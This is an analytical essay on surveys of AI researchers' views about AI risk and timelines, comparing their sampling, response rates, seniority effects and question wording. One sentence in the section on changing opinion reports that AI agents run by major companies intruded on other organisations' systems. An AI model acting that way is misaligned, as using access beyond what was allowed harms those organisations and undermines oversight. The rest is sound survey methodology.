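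Concern may also affect which veterans answer. If concerned veterans were 1.5 times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, 38% of all veterans would be concerned, rather than 48%. With veterans at 10% of the list, the corrected overall figure would be 56.3%, only 1.5 points below the published one.

The result changes much more if we count only the senior researchers in the sample. The share of concerned researchers then falls from 57.8% to 48%. This changes the target population rather than correcting for nonresponse.

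### Differences by region and gender

Opinions about timing differ more clearly by region than by seniority. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who studied elsewhere. This comparison is also much firmer than those by seniority, because the chart for region covers 1,609 people, 624 of whom studied in Asia. Grace and colleagues report that in both 2016 and 2022, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America.

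If people who studied in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate, as AI Impacts reports in its FAQ, they were 39% of respondents but about 46% of the people invited. Weighting their answers by their share of the people invited would make the HLMI date about ten months earlier. If highly cited researchers expect HLMI later, as in the example above, the two corrections would roughly cancel out.

AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would find that AI will arrive sooner and be riskier, because researchers from Asia are under-represented. The claim about timing is well supported, but whether the claim about risk holds depends on the question. As AI Impacts points out, people who studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. But when asked about the overall impact of HLMI, they gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, the same as people who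 studied in North America. They also gave a higher median for an extremely good outcome (15%, compared with 10% in the North American group) and a lower median for an outcome that is bad on balance (10%, compared with 15%).

| Comparison | When HLMI will arrive | Extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia or elsewhere | 11 years earlier for Asia | Higher median for extinction in Asia, same median for "extremely bad" |
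| Women or men | – | Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Industry or academia | – | Same medians for extinction and "extremely bad" |
| More or fewer citations | No significant difference | No clear pattern |
| More or fewer years in field | No significant difference | Less concern with more years |

Women generally gave lower probabilities than men to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and they were less likely to answer the survey. An unbiased survey would therefore probably find slightly less concern about extinction and slightly less hope of extremely good outcomes. Grace and colleagues do not report the size of the difference between men's and women's answers. The comparison with non-respondents suggests that women were about 9.5% of the people invited and 6.6% of respondents. If the share of concerned researchers were 20 points lower among women than among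 men, the survey would overstate the overall share by about 0.6 points.

This finding may also be less certain than the one about region. If it comes from the 369 respondents whose records Grace and colleagues looked up, it is based on about 24 women.

### Why people with more years in a field may be less concerned

If concern really does decline with years in the field, the most obvious explanation is that someone who has worked on AI for 20 years has seen confident predictions fail and may discount the latest ones.

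This explanation has two problems. First, the question about overall impact asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so doubts about whether it will arrive soon should not affect the answer. Experience would have to change people's views in some other way, for example by making them more confident that engineers can fix dangerous faults. Second, people working in AI have not mainly experienced slow progress. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in their area, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first.

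The difference may also be generational. People who trained before 2003 began their careers when few colleagues discussed extinction from AI, whereas recent students have heard about it since they started. If so, opinions depend on when people entered research and need not change as they gain experience.

The seniority table can be used to compare these two explanations because its cut-offs match. Researchers who started a PhD by 2018, 2013 or 2003 did so at least 5, 10 or 20 years before the 2023 survey.

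| Minimum number of years | Concerned, by years since starting a PhD | Concerned, by years in current field | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.8% | 54.4% | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 58.5% | 51.4% | 7.1 points |
| 20 | 54.7% | 48.0% | 6.7 points |

Concern is lower among people who have spent a long time in one field than among those who started a PhD equally long ago. If generation were the main cause, the two columns should be similar, since both measures identify people who started long ago. The difference counts against a purely generational explanation, although gaps of 4 to 7 points could be due to chance if the groups are small. People who started a PhD long ago but entered their current field more recently must be raising the PhD figures. For example, suppose half of those who started a PhD by 2003 also have at least 20 years in their field, and 48% of this half are concerned. About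 61% of the other half must then be concerned, the same as the estimate for people with less than 5 years in the field.

Differences between subfields could produce the same pattern even if experience had no effect. Nobody has worked on large language models for 20 years, so people who have spent that long in one field must work on older subjects, such as planning or computer vision. Suppose 65% of researchers in newer subfields and 45% in older ones are concerned, regardless of experience. If 80% of newcomers but only 15% of veterans work in newer subfields, then 61% of newcomers and 48% of veterans would be concerned.

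Grace and colleagues could test this by comparing the answers of newcomers and veterans in the same subfield. If subfields explain the pattern, the difference should disappear. AI Impacts got similar answers about extinction when it added four venues in 2023, but this is weak evidence about subfields because each of these venues publishes work on many subjects.

The difference could also come from who stays in research. People who become concerned about AI may leave for policy work, or for companies that publish little, and so no longer be invited to surveys. Suppose 61% of a group of newcomers are concerned and nobody changes their mind. If half of the unconcerned still publish 20 years later, but only 29% of the concerned do, about 48% of those who remain will be concerned. Worry about AI probably wasn't the reason so many people left research over the past 20 years, since the topic was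 obscure for much of that time. But concern could be linked to other reasons for leaving, such as an interest in politics or in working at a start-up.

Following the same researchers over time would help to separate these explanations. If experience reduces concern, individual researchers should become less concerned the longer they work in a field, after adjusting for changes in opinion across the profession. If the difference comes from generation, subfield or who stays in the field, it could persist without any individual changing their mind.

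## What surveys that recruit differently report

The few very experienced researchers in ESPAI were recruited from the same lists and through the same emails as everyone else. Other surveys recruited AI researchers differently, so their results are a partly independent check. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed a random sample of people who had posted AI papers online. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wrote mainly to conference authors, but also to doctoral students and members of an AI safety fellowship.

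Some older polls recruited senior researchers directly. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, including the 100 most-cited authors in AI. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are honoured for long-standing contributions to the field.

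Three more surveys fall between these approaches. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. AAAI published a survey of its members in 2025, and the news site Cybernews polled AI paper authors in October 2026. Two questions in the table concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed people at those tasks.

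| Survey | People invited | Answers (response rate) | Career mix | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | Senior by citations | Probability that human-level AI turns out extremely bad | Mean 8% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 193 AAAI Fellows | 80 (41%) | Senior by honours | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 67.5% in more than 25 years, 25% never |
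| NLP survey, 2022 | 6,323 authors of at least two recent papers | 327 (5%) | – | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agree |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Median of 5 years in their area | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 authors of online papers | 4,260 analysed (7.6% started) | 77% in universities or research organisations, 71% with PhDs | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% name existential risk |
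| Field, 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 (10%) | 66% academic, 16% industry, 9% AI safety | Are catastrophic risks from AI generally overstated? | 43% agree |
| AAAI, 2025 | AAAI members | 475 | – | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Authors of AI papers | 103 | – | What should happen to the pace of frontier AI? | 55% slow it or pause it |

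Nearly every row reports answers to a different question, so the last column does not rank these groups from least to most worried. A researcher could be in the majority in both the AAAI and Cybernews rows and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

### The survey of 4,000 authors

O'Donovan's team, based at University College London, had no register of AI researchers to sample from either, so they used arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 articles posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and found 165,226 different authors. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors and sent two reminders. They offered no payment and kept the survey open for about a month in summer 2024.

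The team chose arXiv because it is popular with researchers outside universities, including those in companies and the public sector. This was a reasonable way to address one weakness of ESPAI, whose invitation lists miss people who don't publish at leading venues. It only partly worked, since 77% of respondents were in universities or research organisations and 23% were in industry or government.

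The list also covers more fields than ESPAI's. It includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 people said it did not involve AI at all. Whether this breadth is an advantage depends on the target population. A biologist who uses machine learning to classify cells may know a lot about what AI does in a laboratory but have no special knowledge of how the most advanced systems will develop.

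Since 71% of the respondents already had a PhD, at most about 29% could have been doctoral students. Grace and colleagues do not report the same figure for ESPAI, so we can't tell which sample is more junior. A list that covers four years includes many people who published once as students, but a student who posted a paper in 2020 could well have graduated by 2024.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the worries of men and women, of people in different sectors, and of people with different attitudes to AI. They believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far, but they did not compare career stages, so it offers no direct evidence on whether junior and senior researchers disagree.

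### AI Impacts' objections to it

AI Impacts considers this survey weaker than ESPAI in most relevant ways, despite its size. It objects that the response rate was 4%, that the researchers report no efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, that they chose the survey population themselves without being transparent about it, and that they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts was assessing results released in 2025, before the fuller paper of March 2026.

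The 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues give includes everyone who started the survey, while the 4% includes only those whose answers the team analysed. Neither is directly comparable with ESPAI's 15%, which leaves out addresses that did not work. The next table shows the response rates for both surveys as shares of all the addresses emailed.

| Stage | O'Donovan's survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
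| Addresses emailed | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Started or opened the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Counted as respondents | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

ESPAI's rates were 2.1 to 3.2 times as high, so AI Impacts is right that they were higher, but its comparison of 4% with 15% somewhat overstates the gap. ESPAI also paid $50, which may account for much of the difference.

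The 2026 paper weakens two of the other objections. It gives the four categories, the dates and the number of authors, so the survey population is now fairly clear. It also explains that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. If all 1,058 exclusions were due to missing consent, the team had little choice, and the exclusions would matter only if people who skipped the form had unusual opinions.

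The objection about nonresponse bias still applies. O'Donovan and colleagues sent reminders, but their paper doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents the way AI Impacts did in 2023. They accept that people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They also point out that their response rate is in line with the 8% in a similar survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues. As with AI Impacts' own benchmarks, a similar response rate doesn't show that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

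In the paper, they reply to AI Impacts only in a footnote, where they call its response "interesting" and refer readers to it. Their own objection is to ESPAI's questions. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves them no room to frame the risks differently. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey.

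AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable. It argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be advising. It also argues that even uncertain guesses can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

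### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The best-known result of O'Donovan's survey comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. About 126 people (3.4%) gave answers that were sorted under existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents this result in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as a clear corrective to media hype. She acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgement.

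This 3% can't be compared directly with ESPAI's 5%, or with the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, because ESPAI respondents estimated how likely an outcome is, while respondents to the open question named their main worry. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and an 80% chance that it spreads false stories during elections. This person would answer 5% in ESPAI but, if asked for one worry, might well write "misinformation". If every AI researcher answered this way, ESPAI's median would be 5% and nobody would name extinction in O'Donovan's survey.

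Answers to the open question were also spread across many categories. The most common worry was malicious use, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked 16th, but several related worries were counted separately, and ESPAI's wording covers some of those worries.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
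| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

These categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit on their combined share because one answer can count in several. Some answers about malicious use may belong here too. Karanam notes that few people explained what kind of misuse they had in mind, so "bad actors" could mean people who engineer a pandemic or people who send spam.

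The selection formula from earlier shows that the two surveys can't differ mainly because different people answered them. If researchers whose top worry is extinction were only half as likely as others to answer O'Donovan's survey, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%. For their true share to be 38%, they would have to be about one seventeenth as likely to answer. A different mix of employers wouldn't explain much of the gap either, because Karanam reports that the share was about the same in academia and industry. Even among the 51% of respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment.

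There is still a serious argument that the 3% should lower our confidence in the 5%. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. Someone who really believes that probability and weighs harms by their size should worry more about extinction than about biased software or lost jobs. If 38% of O'Donovan's respondents would also have given at least 10%, only about one in eleven of that group named extinction first. Perhaps the others don't take their own probabilities very seriously and give a number only when asked.

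ESPAI gives some support to this reading, since its respondents gave higher probabilities to a narrower version of the extinction question. But people don't usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by deaths. Many drivers accept that a crash could kill them and would still name money or their children's schooling as their main worry. The 3% is therefore good evidence that extinction does not dominate AI researchers' thinking, but much weaker evidence about how likely they think extinction is.

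The rest of O'Donovan's survey is consistent with this. Only 9% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater than or about equal to the risks. Bao and colleagues, who contacted only papers' corresponding authors, found that 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the 20.6% who were simply positive. A person can see high risks and high benefits, think the benefits are worth the risks, and give extinction a 5% chance.

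### Polls of senior researchers

People usually cite Etzioni's 2016 poll as evidence that eminent researchers are less worried than ESPAI suggests. He gave Fellows a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book and asked when they expected it. No one chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. He published the results in MIT Technology Review with the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

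Etzioni asked the Fellows about timing, though, not danger. Most of their answers on timing also agree with ESPAI's. The researchers in ESPAI's 2016 survey expected HLMI in 45 years, and anyone who held that view would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, which is another reason to choose a late date. The quarter who answered "never" may be a real difference between Fellows and other researchers, but ESPAI doesn't list "never" as an option, so it's hard to know how many of its respondents would have chosen it.

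Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a more direct comparison because they asked all four groups the same questions. The 100 most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, which the survey defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 2040. The gap was wider on risk. On average, the most-cited authors put the probability of an extremely bad outcome (an existential catastrophe) at 8%, and the conference participants put it at 24%.

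This is one of the few cases where the respondents differed but the questions and the period were the same, and the difference in answers was large. However, it compares eminent researchers with AGI enthusiasts, so it doesn't isolate seniority. ESPAI is a better comparison for that, because AI Impacts uses a very similar question about overall impact. Its respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9% in 2023, compared with 8% from the most-cited authors a decade earlier.

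The match is striking, but only 29 of the most-cited authors answered. If one of them had said 100% instead of 0%, the average would have risen by more than 3 points. Opinions may also have changed a good deal between 2013 and 2023. The safest reading is that this small group of senior people shows no sign of the near-zero estimates that critics of ESPAI would expect.

Surveys can also find experienced people by job title. In 2023, the polling company Generation Lab surveyed 213 computer science professors. Sampling only professors excludes students, which avoids the complaint that ESPAI's respondents are too junior. But many computer science professors don't work on AI, and a professor in their first year counts the same as one in their thirtieth.

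These old polls are useful as history, but they don't show what senior researchers think now. Allowing for differences in what they asked, none clearly contradicts ESPAI.

### Surveys that mixed their recruitment

Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, around 100 were PhD students in machine learning, and roughly 20 were Field's LinkedIn connections. Field also sent the survey to AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

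Recruiting through a safety fellowship seems likely to exaggerate concern, and the safety researchers did answer very differently. Field asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows each group's average.

| Statement | AI safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
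| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Yet few respondents were safety researchers. The published percentages fit a total of 86 people who gave their occupation, 8 of whom worked on AI safety. Excluding those 8 would raise the whole-sample average for the second statement from 3.13 to about 3.3. AI Impacts makes the same argument about safety researchers in ESPAI.

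Field's results are more useful as evidence about question wording. In the whole sample of 111 people, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A journalist could therefore use the same survey to show either that AI experts are alarmed or that they think the alarm is excessive.

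Field also found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. As with ESPAI's respondents who had thought more about the subject, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the concern came first. The academic group combines PhD students with professors, so these averages don't show how answers differ by seniority.

Michael and colleagues' NLP survey had a stricter entry requirement than ESPAI. It targeted people with at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues, which excludes students who have co-written only one. This makes the population less junior, although plenty of doctoral students have two papers. Of the 6,323 people in this population, 327 (about 5%) answered. About 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

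This is lower than the 48% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in the same year. But "plausible" has no fixed probability, so one researcher may use it for a 2% risk and another only for risks of at least 20%. The NLP question also has a deadline, which the ESPAI question on overall impact lacks, and a nuclear war need not cause extinction. We can't tell whether the 12-point difference comes from the questions' wording, from NLP researchers' opinions or from who answered.

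AAAI's 2025 survey asked mostly about the direction of research. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of its 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The 76% figure is compatible with ESPAI's early dates for HLMI, because a researcher can doubt today's methods and still expect someone to invent a better one within 20 years.

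The Pew Research Center also started with conference authors when recruiting experts, but it asked them much more general questions than ESPAI did. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, and both groups wanted more regulation. Someone who expects large benefits from AI and a small chance of disaster could have given typical answers to both surveys.

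### The report that most researchers want to slow down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Its description of the survey closely matches the Cybernews survey, which two other outlets cover in more detail. Playtech's Romanian article, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says that Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October, all of whom had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints.

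The "more than half" combines the 39.2% who chose slowing development with the 15.7% who chose a temporary pause, for a total of 54.9%. "Stopping" is a strong word for what the second group chose, since the pause would be temporary. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

These percentages correspond to 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102. Even if the 102 were a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% interval for the combined figure would run from about 45% to 65%, so the survey could not establish that a majority agreed. There is little reason to treat them as a random sample, because neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account, gives the number of people invited or a response rate. If researchers who want to slow down were 1.22 times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be half.

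Playtech does give respondents' regions (43.7% in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America) and warns that the survey is not a consensus of the scientific community. Neither account breaks respondents down by seniority.

The survey is more informative about how answers depend on the question, because Cybernews asked the same people about danger in several ways.

| What respondents said | Share |
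|---|---|
| It is very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years | 63.7% |
| There is at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its designers did not intend, is the biggest risk of the next ten years | 20.4% |
| AI's long-term effect on humanity will be extremely negative | 9.7% |

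Every row has the same sample and dates, but the share who sound worried ranges from under 10% to almost 64%. ESPAI and O'Donovan's survey show the same pattern, but here a difference between samples cannot explain it. People who gave catastrophe a 10% chance did not necessarily expect it, and many of them must have thought another risk was bigger. Respondents most often chose human misuse of AI as the biggest risk, at 37.9%.

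Cybernews's respondents also show why the AAAI result is compatible with early dates. About 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. Holding both is coherent for someone who expects a breakthrough soon, though odd for anyone who thinks AGI already exists.

### When the sample, the date and the wording all change

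Three of these surveys asked about the pace of AI, and their results look like a trend. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* gives the 2023 ESPAI results, and Tech Brew (2025) gives those from O'Donovan's survey.

| Survey | Wanted less speed | Wanted more speed | What the question was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | About 35% | About 35% | Slower or faster than the current pace |
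| O'Donovan's survey, summer 2024 | About 40% | 29% | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 55% | – | Slowing, pausing or maintaining frontier AI |

Researchers may really have become more cautious. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in the months before the Cybernews survey, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, and industry leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more moderate pace. At least some of this probably affected opinion.

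But the questions differ in ways that would produce a rise on their own. A researcher happy with the current pace could reject developing AI "as quickly as possible", and so count as wanting less speed in 2024 but not in 2023. Cybernews asked only about the most advanced ("frontier") systems, and a researcher might want to slow those down while welcoming faster progress in medical imaging. The samples also changed, from authors at leading venues to authors of online papers to 103 people whose recruitment is unclear.

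Polls of the public give a rough idea of how much wording can matter. Hendrix compares five national polls of American adults from 2026, each worded differently. The share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Differences in pollsters' methods and exact dates will account for some of this 22-point spread, which is slightly larger than the 20-point rise among researchers between 2023 and 2026.

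Unless the questions match, we therefore can't infer from a difference between two surveys whether juniors, seniors or worried people are over-represented in one of them. Rough agreement is a little more useful. More than 40% of Cybernews's respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% for extinction or disempowerment in ESPAI's 2024 survey, so both surveys found a worried group despite recruiting differently. They could still share a bias, since worried researchers may be more willing to answer any survey about the future of AI.

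Researchers could separate the effect of wording from the effect of recruitment fairly cheaply. In its next survey, AI Impacts could ask 500 randomly chosen respondents O'Donovan's open question before any mention of extinction. If about 3% named existential risk, with a margin of error of less than 2 points, the two surveys' respondents would have similar priorities. If 15% did, either ESPAI would be attracting a more worried group or opinion would have changed since 2024, and O'Donovan's team could find out which by asking their own list again.

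## Whether junior researchers can stand for expert opinion

Even if every invited researcher answered ESPAI, people could still disagree about whether the result was expert opinion. "Expert opinion" can mean what people who publish AI research think on average, what the people who know most about the question think, or the most accurate forecast available, whoever makes it.

If most people who publish are students, a sample made up mostly of students can represent the field's opinion and still fail to capture informed opinion. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 authors have studied what might happen once machines outperform people. Some of those 100 may be students, but the average answer of all 1,000 is a poor guide to what the 100 think. The best forecaster might be an economist who has never published at an AI conference.

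### The criticism in Scientific American

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to her invitation to the 2023 survey. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who answer more often are those who get less email or are keen to be heard, "so more junior people", and that this may affect "the amount of wisdom captured".

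Her first point agrees with AI Impacts' finding that highly cited authors answered less often. The point about wisdom concerns informed opinion, which neither response rates nor a comparison of answers can test. If veterans are less concerned than newcomers, they may know better or they may be out of date.

Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had not invited authors from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. This objection is about researchers' fields rather than their ages. Someone who studies how AI systems harm people may know more about the technology's consequences than someone who makes image recognition faster.

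Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built. He also doubted that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis", and would prefer to fund research on each risk and benefit. If he is right, the survey measures informed opinion poorly at every career stage, because professors who spend 16 minutes on it don't perform a careful risk analysis either.

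Mitchell and Dietterich are both senior researchers who did not answer, but their reasons affect bias differently. Mitchell's habit with email has no obvious connection to her views on extinction, whereas Dietterich declined because of how the survey treated the subject. Reweighting by seniority would correct for the missing senior researchers if most of them are like Mitchell, but not if most are like Dietterich.

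One reply to Mitchell is that junior people do much of the research. In machine learning, a student often runs the experiments while a professor supervises several projects. A student who trains language models every day may know more about how they fail than a supervisor who last wrote code ten years ago. This is a good argument about what current systems can do, but it is weaker for the long-run effects of HLMI, since nobody has worked with HLMI.

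Katja Grace replied in the article that it is important to know whether most of the surveyed researchers consider existential risk a concern. This reply defends the survey as a measure of representative opinion. Grace and colleagues make much weaker claims about its accuracy. They describe respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skills or knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence AI. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make educated guesses.

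### Seniority and forecasting skill

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting and checking political experts' predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations. Years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy, and better-known experts were somewhat less reliable than less known ones. This evidence comes from politics rather than AI research, but it counts against assuming that senior people forecast better.

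Grace and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Tamara Savage and colleagues, *A Strategy to Improve Expert Technology Forecasts*, as evidence that subject experts often forecast poorly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first ESPAI, gave some reasons for optimism about forecasting. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, as have some trends in AI performance. The average of many people's predictions also tends to be more accurate than the prediction of a randomly chosen individual. Neither advantage depends on seniority, since students can extend trend lines as well as professors.

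The 2017 paper suggested using its forecasts of specific milestones as a later test, because respondents expected AI to reach many of those milestones within ten years. Some of the forecasts can now be checked. Respondents expected AI to translate about as well as an amateur human translator by 2024 and to write good high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do both by the end of 2023, so these forecasts were slightly late. Respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early.

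Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents to later surveys gave later dates for 15. This suggests that the 2016 forecasts were mostly too early, but some of the shift comes from the method. The curves that Grace and colleagues fit to the answers begin at the date of the survey, so no forecast from the 2023 survey could be earlier than October 2023, even for something AI could already do. If respondents in 2016 expected a task by 2020, its date in the 2023 survey had to be later.

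The 2023 respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Less than two years after the survey, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contest problems have known solutions, so the systems did not produce new mathematics, but their results made such a long delay look unlikely.

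### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has tested experts on AI more directly. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were subject experts, typically from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants forecast alone before debating in groups, could win prizes for accuracy, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

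According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the AI experts. Defining expert opinion by forecasting record instead of knowledge of AI would therefore lower the estimate by a factor of about eight. No comparison of junior and senior researchers in ESPAI shows a gap nearly as large.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These covered AI as well as subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and subject experts had almost the same accuracy overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups underestimated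 progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the Olympiad.

| What AI achieved | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
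| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, someone who answered 50% to each would have beaten both groups. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. This supports ESPAI's practice of combining many answers. But this cancels out errors only when they point in different directions, and here most participants erred in the same direction.

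In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The more accurate participants did not hold different views on extinction from the rest, so their accuracy did not help to settle the dispute about it.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, compared several groups' forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Machine-learning researchers also underestimated it but had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress. Knowledge of the field therefore seems to help with near-term questions about AI.

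Superforecasters built their records in forecasting tournaments. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession next year, are specific, have a deadline and produce a clear answer. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate rests on the assumption that their skill carries over.

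### A panel chosen for prominence

The institute's next project comes closer to what Mitchell would presumably want. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, leading economists, AI company staff and researchers at policy institutes. Those invited could recommend others who met certain standards.

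The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and their median citation count was 7,100, compared with AI Impacts' middle seniority cut-off of 1,000. LEAP also takes more effort than ESPAI. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and panelists explain their reasoning in writing, which partly answers Dietterich's complaint. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy.

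Although people were chosen for their prominence, only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 on the lists completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with the original list of experts, which did not include the names and recommendations they added later.

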